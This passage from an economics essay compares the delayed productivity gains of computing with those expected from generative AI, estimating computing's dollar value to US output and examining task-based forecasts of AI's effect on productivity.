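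For a whole economy, the same error has two parts:

measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − (yearly rise in unmeasured investment ÷ output) + (unmeasured capital's income share × its growth)

When a technology is new, unmeasured investment rises quickly and there is little unmeasured capital to contribute to output, so the middle term dominates and measured TFP growth is too low. Later the investment levels off while the capital keeps contributing, and measured TFP growth is too high. Over time, the error in measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape.

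Nobody records the missing investment, so Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson inferred it from the stock market. When investors value a firm's computers at far more than the firm paid, they are presumably also valuing the reorganisation that came with the computers. After correcting for the investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, the three economists found that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure. By comparison, in growth-accounting estimates, the use and production of IT raised output per hour by about 35% between 1974 and 2012.

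The 15.9% estimate depends heavily on share prices reflecting the value of useful capital. If investors were too optimistic about IT-heavy firms, or if those firms earned high profits because they faced little competition, the method would count the extra market value as useful capital. Oliner and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different method. When they added estimates of intangible investment to the accounts, the gain in productivity growth from 1995 to 2000 became larger and the performance after 2000 became weaker, as one would expect if firms reorganised in the first period and benefited in the second.

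### Firms that reorganised

Studies of individual firms can test these explanations more directly, because firms bought computers at different times and used them differently. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's *Paradox Lost?* (1996) estimated how output varied with spending on computers, other capital and staff at 367 large US firms from 1987 to 1991. An extra dollar of computer capital went with about 81 cents of extra output a year, which is high even after allowing for how quickly computers lose value. Computer prices were falling by 11% a year in the late 1980s, so assuming a 4% net return and 30% depreciation, a dollar of computer capital would cost about 45 cents a year to own.

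The gap could mean that computers were an exceptionally good investment, or that firms had also spent money on something else that made the computers useful, and the estimated return on computers included the return on that other spending. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt separated these explanations by comparing growth in computer stock with productivity growth at each of 527 large US firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as they cost. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Computers don't become five times as productive with age, so the difference suggests that firms took years to make the changes that paid off.

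Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) looked for those changes by surveying about 300 large US firms on how they organised work. Firms that used a lot of IT were more likely to rely on teams, give workers more authority over decisions and employ more educated staff, and IT contributed more to output in firms that did these things. Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang (2002) found that a dollar of computer capital was associated with about $10 of stock market value, compared with about $1 for a dollar of ordinary capital. The difference was largest in firms that combined computers with this style of organisation.

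All these studies may credit computers with gains that came from good management, since well-run firms may both buy computers and organise work sensibly. Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen partly addressed this problem in *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) by studying takeovers in Britain. After an American multinational bought a British establishment, the establishment's IT became more productive. Takeovers by multinationals from other countries had no such effect. The paper attributes most of the American advantage to stricter management of people, such as promoting and rewarding good performers and dealing with poor ones. This supports the idea that computers needed a certain kind of organisation to raise productivity, though it also shows that management accounted for much of the gain.

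The firm studies are the best evidence that reorganisation delayed computing's gains. They cannot show how much the whole economy gained, because a firm can raise its output by taking customers from a slower rival. In the national data, TFP grew no faster in industries that used IT heavily than in others until after 2000.

### Gains that statisticians couldn't see

The remaining explanation is that computers raised output all along but the statistics did not capture it. An article in Issues in Science and Technology tested this by dividing the US economy into 34 sectors and comparing heavy and light computer users. Before 1973, labour productivity in the five manufacturing sectors that later used the most computers grew by 2.8% a year, against 3.1% in other manufacturing. From 1990 to 1996, it grew by 5.7% a year in those five sectors and 2.6% in the others. Outside manufacturing, it grew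 at almost the same rate in both groups, 0.9% and 0.8%.

Service industries held more than three-quarters of the computers, so either computers did little for most of their users or statisticians were failing to measure services properly. There was good reason to suspect poor measurement, because the output of services is harder to count than that of factories. The national accounts extrapolated banks' output from their number of employees, so banks' measured labour productivity couldn't grow, however much cash machines and online banking helped customers.

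The computer industry was a heavy user of computers, so part of the manufacturing gap may come from making computers rather than using them. TFP growth across the 34 sectors was unrelated to computer use. The sectors with many computers produced more per hour mostly because their workers had more equipment.

Mismeasurement also has to get worse over time to explain a slowdown. If statisticians miss the same amount of growth every year, measured growth is too low throughout, but the measured slowdown is correct. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2017) examines whether free digital services could account for the fade after 2004. Had productivity kept growing at its earlier pace, Americans would have produced at least $3 trillion more a year by 2015. Existing estimates of consumers' gains from the internet and related technology came to a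 fraction of that. Productivity growth also slowed in many other rich countries, and it did not slow more in those that made or used more IT. Mismeasurement probably hid some of computing's benefits in the 1980s, particularly in banking and retailing, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern of delay, surge and fade.

### How fast people have taken up AI

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted computers. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), who run a nationally representative US survey, measured adoption from the first mass-market version of each technology. Nearly 40% of working-age adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT appeared, compared with about 20% who used a personal computer (PC) three years after the IBM PC launched in 1981. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) puts the share using generative AI at 54.6%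 by 2025. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) also concludes that AI has spread faster than both PCs and the internet had at comparable stages.

The lead is much smaller at work, where Bick and colleagues found that workers had taken up generative AI only about as fast as they had the PC. Much of the advantage elsewhere comes from price. In 1984 a PC cost more than a month's wages for most people, while ChatGPT is free to try and runs on a phone or computer they already own. The comparison also depends on the starting date. Businesses had been using mainframes for almost thirty years when IBM launched its PC, and researchers had worked on neural networks for almost eighty when ChatGPT came out.

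The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much of their work involves it. Early in 2026, 43% of US workers said they used AI on the job, but it took up only 5.2% of all work hours, according to TechInformed. Poleg, who charts the quarterly survey, puts the share of employed adults who used generative AI for work in the past week at nearly four in ten by mid-2026, up from about three in ten in late 2024. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers used generative AI in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, but that fewer than half did in most of those occupations and tasks. Some people used it for many more tasks than colleagues who did similar work.

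Firms show the same mixture. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US companies for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and describe adoption as widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than their companies' own figures showed. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cost-cutting. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reports that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

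Survey answers also give a rough upper limit on how much AI has raised productivity so far. Workers reported that generative AI saved 2.16% of all work hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.62% a year earlier, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026). If they had used all of that time to produce more at their usual rate, AI would have raised output per hour by about 2.2% in total, including a little over half a percentage point in the latest year. The real effect is probably smaller, because people may overestimate the time they save or spend it on things that add nothing to output.

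### What the productivity figures show

US labour productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6% and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026). The quarterly figure will probably be revised up, because on 25 November the government raised its estimate of third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3% (RTTNews, *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3*, 2026). If hours stay as first reported, the revision would add about a quarter of a point to the 2.1% rise over the year.

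*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco analysis, splits the growth into its sources. The bank's TFP measure excludes the effect of utilisation, which is how intensively firms use their workers and machines. The last row of the table is labour productivity growth minus TFP growth. This remainder comes from more capital per hour, higher utilisation, and a more skilled or experienced workforce.

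| US business sector, % a year | 1996–2004 | 2005–22 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Adjusted TFP growth | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

TFP supplied about three-fifths of the growth in output per hour during the computer boom, but less than a third since 2023. Capital investment and higher utilisation have contributed 1.3 percentage points a year since then, nearly double their earlier contribution. Productivity growth from higher utilisation is temporary, because firms cannot work the same staff and machines harder every year, and growth from investment lasts only as long as firms keep adding to their capital.

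Most economists who have looked for AI's contribution have found little. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. The timing supports them, because labour productivity rose by 2.7% in 2024 (Marketplace, *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025), when far fewer people used AI at work than do now. Growth over the latest four quarters is slower, even allowing for the GDP revision. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Goldman Sachs analysis that found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses.

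Comparisons between industries give mixed results. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that productivity has grown faster in industries with higher AI adoption, by similar amounts in the United States and Europe. They do not claim that AI caused the difference, and industries that were already improving quickly may have adopted it sooner. Using US industry accounts, Highfill and Samuels found that AI raised productivity in their main model, but the result was less robust in an alternative model.

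Li compared each industry's contribution to overall productivity growth in 2024–25 with its contribution in 2006–19. Among the industries with the highest AI adoption, which are professional services, information, finance and education, only professional services stood out with a larger contribution. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Both findings about information can be true, because they cover different periods and an industry's contribution also depends on its size. If AI is already raising productivity, software and media companies are a likely place to see it first.

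### An early J-curve or a weak effect

Brynjolfsson thinks the gains from AI have started to arrive. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* describes an article in which he estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade, and argued that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". In J-curve terms, this would mean that firms had finished much of their reorganising and were starting to benefit from it. The Decoder notes that spending on AI data centres may account for much of the GDP growth he relied on, and that he co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.

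The harvest argument has another problem. In the model, a harvest raises measured TFP because firms get output from uncounted capital, but the San Francisco Fed's adjusted TFP has grown only slightly faster than before. Executives also describe shallow use of AI, which makes it unlikely that most firms have finished reorganising.

A more plausible version puts AI at the start of the curve, where unmeasured investment hides real gains. The J-curve formula implies that hiding TFP growth as fast as that of 1996–2004 would require unmeasured investment to have risen by 1.3% of business output every year since early 2023. By mid-2026 it would be about $1 trillion a year higher than in early 2023. *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (Messer, 2026) puts business spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30 billion to $40 billion. If businesses spent $10 on reorganisation for every dollar of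 that, which is a generous reading of the stock market evidence on computers, reorganisation spending would be $300 billion to $400 billion a year. That could hide a meaningful amount of TFP growth, somewhat less than half a percentage point a year, but true TFP growth would still be little more than half its rate in the computer boom.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) offers some support for the hopeful reading. It uses a statistical model that sorts past decades into periods of high and low growth and estimates the chance that the economy is in each. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP. With data ending in 1997, when the boom had already begun, the model gave similarly mixed results, and the probability was again higher for labour productivity than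 for TFP. The present figures are therefore compatible with a boom that will be obvious only later. But the late 1990s are a single case, and the paper doesn't show how often such mixed results appear when there is no boom.

If AI's effect is simply weak, we would also see the present pattern. Investment would raise output per hour while data centres were being built, TFP would hardly move, and growth would slow again when construction stopped. A July note by the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes watching whether AI's effects remain concentrated in investment-led growth or begin to appear in the labour market and in aggregate productivity. It reports limited signs of a broad transformation in the current data. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reached a similar assessment but treats the small aggregate effect as expected while adoption is low.

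Brynjolfsson has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon, who doubts that AI will do as much. Brynjolfsson wins if growth in nonfarm business productivity averages more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to the end of 2029. It has averaged 2.2% so far, so Gordon can win only if it falls to about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. The result will not show whether AI was responsible, because several of the years that put Brynjolfsson ahead came before firms were using it widely.

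### How long the lag might last

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how quickly AI changes the economy will depend more on people and organisations than on the abilities of AI systems. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, so their view is compatible with both striking new models and slow growth in output per hour. The history of computing supports their view, since computers also improved very quickly throughout the 1980s, before the productivity gains came. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, who expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, similarly note that economies have taken a long time to absorb past revolutionary technologies.

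Stephen Messer, who co-founded an AI company, expects AI to show up in the productivity data in five to eight years, compared with fifteen for computers. He argues that each new technology has spread faster than the last, and says his customers now fix mistakes in weeks instead of years. Counting from ChatGPT's release, the effect would appear between 2027 and 2030. Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI could speed up innovation itself, and that growth could then stay well above its long-run average (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*).

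Replacing equipment should delay AI less than it delayed electricity and computing. Factory owners put off electrifying because their buildings and steam engines were still sound, and offices had to buy and wire up their computers. Most firms that adopt AI rent it from a supplier, as a column from the Japanese research institute RIETI points out, so they have little equipment to replace. But firm-level studies of computing suggest that the expensive part was reorganising the work, which firms that rent software still have to do. That work could go much faster if AI agents take over much of the redesign and retraining. Evidence that most firms make only shallow use of AI suggests that this has not yet happened on a large scale.

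A longer lag also raises the growth AI must add to reach $100 trillion. To produce an extra $100 trillion a year by the end of 70 years, AI would have to add 0.19 percentage points a year to world growth if its gains began immediately. If they began after 15 years, it would have to add 0.24 points a year over the remaining 55. If the $100 trillion is instead a present value at a 5% discount rate, the same delay nearly doubles the required addition, from 0.09 to 0.17 points.

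## What computing has been worth in dollars

We can turn the growth-accounting estimates into dollars by subtracting IT's contribution from US output growth in every year, then adding up the gap between the resulting path and actual output. This gives a gross figure, because the people and money that went into computing would otherwise have produced something else, and the value of that is harder to estimate than the gross figure.

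### US output with and without IT

The United States produced $30.8 trillion of output in 2025, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026). Suppose real output had grown by 2.7% a year since 1975. The average since 1947 is 3.1%, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), but that includes the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Output in 1975 was then $8.1 trillion in 2025 dollars. If IT added *c* to the growth rate every year,

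extra output after *t* years = $8.1 trillion × [1.027^*t* − (1.027 − *c*)^*t*]

If IT contributed 0.6 points to annual growth, growth without it would have been 2.1% a year. Output in 2025 would then have been $23.0 trillion, $7.8 trillion less than it was. The yearly gaps over the fifty years add up to $140 trillion, about half of it after 2014. Assuming growth with IT was 3.1% a year instead of 2.7% only lowers the total to $133 trillion.

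IT's contribution changed over time, so a better estimate uses separate figures for each period. Jorgenson and colleagues put it at 0.51 percentage points a year for the whole economy from 1960 to 1995. In the official accounts for the years since 1997, hardware, communications equipment and software contributed 0.43 points a year, and TFP growth in the computer and electronics industry and in computer systems design added 0.24, for a total of 0.67. Using 0.51 until 1995 and 0.67 afterwards gives almost the same answer as a constant 0.6.

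Byrne and colleagues' estimates are higher but cover only nonfarm business, which produces roughly three-quarters of GDP. If their last figure, 0.64 points, held from 2012 to 2025 and IT added nothing in the rest of the economy, the total is $153 trillion. If IT added just as much to growth there, the total is $197 trillion.

| IT's contribution to growth | Extra US output in 2025 | Total, 1976–2025 |
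|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points every year | $4.2 trillion | $74 trillion |
| 0.6 points every year | $7.8 trillion | $140 trillion |
| 1.0 points every year | $11.9 trillion | $219 trillion |
| Whole-economy estimates by period | $7.9 trillion | $135 trillion |
| Byrne and colleagues, nonfarm business only | $8.2 trillion | $153 trillion |
| Byrne and colleagues, applied to all of GDP | $10.4 trillion | $197 trillion |

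All sums are in 2025 dollars. Using the IMF's figure for 2026 output would make each sum about 6% larger. Current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

Fifty years is shorter than the 60 to 80 that computers took to spread. Starting the count in 1960 with the same whole-economy estimates raises the extra output in 2025 to $9.5 trillion and the total to about $190 trillion. This calculation probably overstates the early gains, because 0.51 points is an average for 1960–95 and few firms had computers in the 1960s.

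These totals are undiscounted. If "$100 trillion" is also read as an undiscounted total, computing has passed it in the United States alone, provided it added more than about 0.4 points a year. Computing falls far short if the figure means a yearly gain or a discounted value. Its yearly gain is about $8 trillion, a twelfth of $100 trillion, and the gains from the fifty years after 1975, discounted to that year at 5%, come to $27 trillion.

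But those two targets are for the future world economy, which is much larger than the US economy of 1975, so the gap looks different in percentage terms. US output in 2025 was 34% higher than on the path without IT, while AI would have to raise world output by only 14% over 70 years to add $100 trillion a year.

The world total for computing must be larger than the American one, but it is hard to tell by how much. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the world total would be four times the American one if every country had gained in the same proportion. The true multiple is probably well below four, because many countries adopted computers later and the study of takeovers in Britain suggests that American firms gained more from them.

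### What the money would have done otherwise

In the late 1990s, firms seem to have bought computers partly instead of trucks and machine tools, but the path without IT assumes they would have bought nothing in place of computers. Jorgenson and colleagues found that the contribution of other capital fell while that of IT capital rose. If this substitution explains the whole fall, it offset nearly half of the rise.

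If only half of the contribution from using IT was additional, but all of the contribution from making it was, IT's net contribution would fall to 0.34 points a year before 1995 and about 0.46 afterwards. Extra output in 2025 would be $5.6 trillion, and the fifty-year total would be $94 trillion.

A stricter estimate excludes the gains from using IT. It assumes that every dollar spent on computers, not only the last, earned just the net return available elsewhere. The only lasting gain would then be the TFP growth of the industries that made IT, and the total would be $50 trillion.

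That figure is almost certainly too low. Firms have only so many good uses for another truck or warehouse, so returns would have fallen as they bought more. The figure also covers only IT producers in the United States, but American firms gained from falling computer prices even when the computers came from Asia.

GDP is also a flawed measure of the gain because it includes the cost of replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment. Net domestic product, which excludes that cost for all kinds of capital, was $25.7 trillion in 2025, about $5 trillion less than GDP. According to BEA, American firms invested $627 billion in information processing equipment and $755 billion in software that year, a total of 4.5% of GDP. Computers last only a few years, so much of this spending maintained the existing stock. Even if IT added $7.9 trillion to output in 2025, up to $1.4 trillion of that went back into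 IT.

### The objection from steady growth

*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), shows that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1880, while electrification, the car, antibiotics and the computer arrived. If computing added 0.6 points a year, growth should have risen to about 2.6%, but over the long run it did not rise.

Computing may have replaced sources of growth that were fading, since a country can electrify its factories or build its highways only once. Jones suggests in his slides that the great inventions "kept" growth from slowing. Timothy Taylor, who edits the journal that published the article version, makes the same point in his blog Conversable Economist (2026), writing that the long run of innovations may have been needed just to sustain 2% growth. On this view, growth in income per person would have dropped to about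 1.4% a year without computers, and Americans would now be about a quarter poorer.

The growth accounts partly support this view, since TFP outside IT production added very little to growth before or after the 1995–2004 surge. Income per person held up better than productivity after 1973, partly because a larger share of Americans, especially women, took paid work. The sources of the steady 2% growth therefore changed a lot over time.

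The other interpretation is that computing added little to growth. If growth stays at 2% whichever technology is new, something that changes more slowly may determine the rate, such as the number of people doing research or how well educated they are. On this view, without computers the same engineers and investors would have developed other things, and growth would have been much the same. This interpretation also avoids the coincidence needed for computing to have replaced fading sources of growth, which is that the old sources weakened at just the rate the new one grew, and that something similar happened with earlier technologies.

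Adair Turner (2025), a former chairman of Britain's financial regulator, takes a strong version of this position, arguing in a column that no wave of digital technology so far has measurably affected medium-term growth rates. That is hard to reconcile with the surge of 1995–2004, but a sceptic could accept the surge and count no other gains from computing.

According to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the digital wave's boost to US productivity growth at about 0.8 percentage points a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. That is close to the rise in IT's contribution that Byrne and colleagues found after 1995. Both figures measure only the rise, so they leave out what computers were already adding to growth.

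The same approach gives a dollar value for the surge. In the whole-economy figures from Jorgenson and colleagues, IT's contribution to growth exceeded its earlier average by 0.91 percentage points a year in 1995–2000 and 0.38 points in 2000–05. If computing never added anything beyond that excess, it raised US output by $1.9 trillion in 2025 and by a total of $36 trillion since 1995.

| What counts as a gain from IT | Extra US output in 2025 | Total to 2025 |
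|---|---|---|
| Everything in the growth accounts | $7.9 trillion | $135 trillion |
| Making IT, and half of using it | $5.6 trillion | $94 trillion |
| Making IT only | $3.0 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Only the extra contribution in 1995–2005 | $1.9 trillion | $36 trillion |

The two interpretations differ on what the people who built the computer industry would otherwise have achieved, and no data can settle that. The coincidence is less of a problem if computing was simply the form that progress took in those decades, as electricity was in the 1920s. The view that computing did little depends on one or more other inventions that would have given the economy a similar lift, and it is hard to name one when so little TFP growth came from the rest of the economy. An estimate between the second and third rows of the table seems the most reasonable, though the evidence does not rule out the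 others. Jones attributes the modest effect of so much computing power to weak links, the tasks that computers did not speed up.

### Sellers and users

In 2000 John Chambers, chief executive of the network equipment maker Cisco, predicted that the internet would make up half of GDP by 2010, according to the Gulf Times column. A chart in Jones's slides shows that IT's share of US value added has stayed between 3% and 4.5% since 1985. Jones notes that a desktop computer came to hold 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s. Prices fell about as fast as quantities rose, so IT spending barely changed as a share of the economy.

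A small share of income is compatible with a large gain for buyers. Suppose a unit of computing costs $10 and firms buy ten units, spending $100. The price falls to $1 and they buy a hundred units, again spending $100. The makers' sales haven't changed, but the firms now get the first ten units for $10 in place of $100, and ninety more units that they value at somewhere between $1 and $10 each. If spending stays at $100 at every price in between, the buyers' gain is the area beside the demand curve:

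gain to buyers = $100 × ln(10 ÷ 1) ≈ $230

Each further tenfold fall in price is worth another $230 to them, while the makers continue to take in $100.

In *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance* (1986), Timothy Bresnahan used this kind of reasoning to study mainframe computers in banking, finance and insurance. These industries had no reliable index of output, so he could not measure how much more they produced with computers. Instead, he inferred how much they would have been willing to pay from how many computers they bought as prices fell. He concluded that computerisation brought society large gains that the manufacturers did not capture. The method assumes that banks' purchases reflect what computers were worth to their customers, which is plausible if banks compete for customers but less so if they buy computers to take business from each other.

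In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across US nonfarm business kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. At that rate, innovators would keep about $170 billion of a $7.9 trillion annual gain from IT. The 2.2% share may be too low for computing today, because Nordhaus's data end before the largest technology companies earned most of their profits.

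IT's income share gives a more generous limit. At 4.5% of GDP, the income that went to IT in 2025 was at most about $1.4 trillion, and much of that only covered the cost of making and replacing equipment. If computing raised output by $7.9 trillion, at least four-fifths of the gain went to others through higher wages, lower prices or profits in other industries. With the $5.6 trillion estimate, at least three-quarters did. Technology companies' revenue is therefore a poor guide to what computing added to the economy.

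### Value outside GDP

When a firm uses computers to make something cheaper, real GDP includes the gain if statisticians can measure the firm's output. It includes much less of the gain when the output is free to users. A search engine earns money from advertisers, and GDP includes advertising only through the prices of the goods advertised. It leaves out what the search is worth to the person using it.

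Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure this value in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being* (2019). They asked thousands of Americans whether they would give up a digital service for a given sum, and varied the sum. In 2017 the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 to go without email and $3,600 to go without digital maps. In the Facebook experiments, some participants had to give up the service and received the money, and the median was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In related work, Brynjolfsson and other colleagues estimated that counting Facebook's value to its users would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to US growth, which is up to about a sixth of IT's total measured contribution.

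The larger sums deserve caution. The answers about search engines were hypothetical, since nobody had to give them up, and the sums can't be added together because the services overlap. People may also want to keep a service mainly because everyone else is on it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found that US college students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their classmates stayed, but would on average have *paid* $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. For these students, at least, the $59 reflected the harm of being left out more than the benefit of TikTok.

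Earlier technologies also had benefits that GDP missed. Radio and television were free to listeners and viewers, and GDP never included most of what antibiotics were worth to the people they saved. Counting the unmeasured benefits of computing but not those of earlier technologies would exaggerate what computers did. Syverson also found that the value of free services falls far short of the output lost to the productivity slowdown.

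Turner uses the same gap between value and GDP to argue that AI will not raise measured growth much. The more powerful a technology is, he writes, the faster it disappears from GDP, because competition drives its price towards the cost of production. In his example, a wonder drug gives everyone a hundred years of perfect health by 2070, automated factories make it with cheap fusion power, and it accounts for almost none of world GDP. He cites the economist Martin Feldstein's 2017 observation that the telecoms industry's share of GDP had hardly changed over three decades in which phones became powerful computers.

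As a technology gets cheaper, its contribution to economic growth depends on how much more of it people buy, because that determines both its share of income and how fast its use grows. Suppose a technology earns 4% of income and gets 30% cheaper every year. If buyers use 43% more of it each year, its share stays at 4% and it keeps adding about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth. If they use only 10% more each year, its share falls to 0.3% within ten years, and its contribution falls from 0.4 points to 0.03.

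Spending on computing has so far tended to rise as prices fall, as it did in the United States in the 1990s, when computer prices collapsed. Demand for a drug is more limited, since a healthy person has no use for a double dose.

Turner's claim is also too strong for technologies that do fade. Statisticians calculate real GDP by linking each year's growth to the next, so if they track the drug's price correctly as it falls, the gain stays in the record even after spending on the drug has dwindled. Real GDP misses the benefit of having the drug at all, which is the difference between the launch price and what patients would have been willing to pay. New products create this benefit on the day they go on sale, so the more a technology consists of new products, the more GDP understates its value.

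GDP can also overstate how useful a technology is. Turner's example is law, where computers let each side search every precedent. If both sides do so, neither gains an advantage, and their clients pay for the searches. The same is true when firms use data to target advertising at one another's customers. Such spending raises the sales of IT companies and their suppliers without making anyone else better off.

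Of the fourteen forecasts of AI's effect that Cunningham compares, published between March 2023 and September 2025, thirteen do not discuss the value that users get beyond what they pay. They are forecasts of output or productivity, so the comparable figures for computing are the dollar gains in measured GDP, excluding the value of free services.

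## Forecasts that add up AI's savings task by task

Most economists who forecast AI's effect on measured output estimate how many work tasks AI can do or speed up and how much it saves on each, then add up the savings across the economy. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu set out this method in a 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). Others have since put their own numbers into much the same formula and estimated gains up to thirty times as large as his.

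### The formula and its first two sets of inputs

The formula multiplies four fractions:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can do × share of those where using it pays × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

These forecasts rely on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a small improvement makes one activity cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, TFP rises by 0.2%.

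Acemoglu assumed that AI could do tasks worth 20% of GDP and that using it would be profitable in 23% of them within ten years, so it would affect 4.6% of the economy. It would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of their cost. Multiplying 4.6%, 27% and 53.5% gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The 2024 version of his paper gave 0.71%, which corresponds to a labour share of 57%.

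A few months later, *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) used the same formula and got 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator updated in November 2026, lists the two sets of inputs side by side. The last column below starts from Acemoglu's 0.66% and replaces his inputs one after another.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Ten-year TFP gain after the change |
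|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those where it pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 4.3% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 6.8% |

The first two inputs account for about four-fifths of the gap in proportional terms, and the share of tasks AI can do accounts for nearly half by itself. Acemoglu took that share from a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated how much of each task in US job descriptions a language model could do. Aghion and Bunel instead used a study of which human abilities each job needs and whether AI has them. That test is looser because a job can depend on reading and reasoning and still consist mostly of things a language model cannot do.

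The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that at current costs, replacing human visual inspection would be profitable for US firms in only that share of cases. Aghion and Bunel objected that costs fall. The share rises to about 50% in ten years if computing gets 22% cheaper a year, and to about 80% if it gets 50% cheaper a year. They also doubted that computer vision was a good guide to generative AI. They had the better argument on this input, because Acemoglu assumed that the price of AI would stay constant for a decade.

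Acemoglu estimated a 27% cost saving by averaging two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer service. Aghion and Bunel added a third, in which programmers worked 56% faster, and used the customer service agents' gain after several months instead of their smaller gain in the first month. Acemoglu thought even 27% was generous, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and to check. Cunningham notes that allowing for harder tasks lowered Acemoglu's forecast productivity gain to less than 0.53% over ten years.

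Aghion and Bunel made another estimate without the formula. They put AI's effect between 0.8 points a year, as in the computer wave, and 1.3 points, the rise in European productivity growth during the electricity wave of the 1920s. These figures often appear with the 0.68 as a single range of about 0.7 to 1.3 points. But the historical estimate assumes that AI will resemble electricity or computing, so we can't use it to judge whether AI will do as much as computing did.

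Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast a figure between the two, 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of extra US TFP growth a year, according to Conversable Economist's *How Much Will AI Increase Productivity* (2025). Among the seven large, rich economies of the G7, they expect the United States to gain the most and Japan the least. Their model also includes the benefit to industries when their suppliers' prices fall.

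### The 2024 inputs against the evidence of 2026

Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% saving per task has held up well. Early in 2026, US workers spent 5.2% of their hours using AI and said it had saved them another 2.16%. Without AI, the same work would have taken about 7.4% of their hours, so AI saved 29% of the time.

His estimate of how much work AI would affect looks too low. Judging by the same survey figures, workers already use AI on more than 7% of their work, compared with the 4.6% he expected after ten years. AI can probably also do more than 20% of tasks, since at least a fifth of workers in an occupation already use generative AI for 40% of job tasks. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI will be used in 30% of the economy's tasks after ten years, which would require use to roughly quadruple by 2034.

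The share of work hours saved rose by 0.54 percentage points in the year to early 2026. If it kept rising at that pace until 2034, workers would save about 6.5% of their hours. With a labour share of 57%, that would raise TFP by 3.7%, or 0.37 percentage points a year, which is within the OECD range and about five times Acemoglu's forecast.

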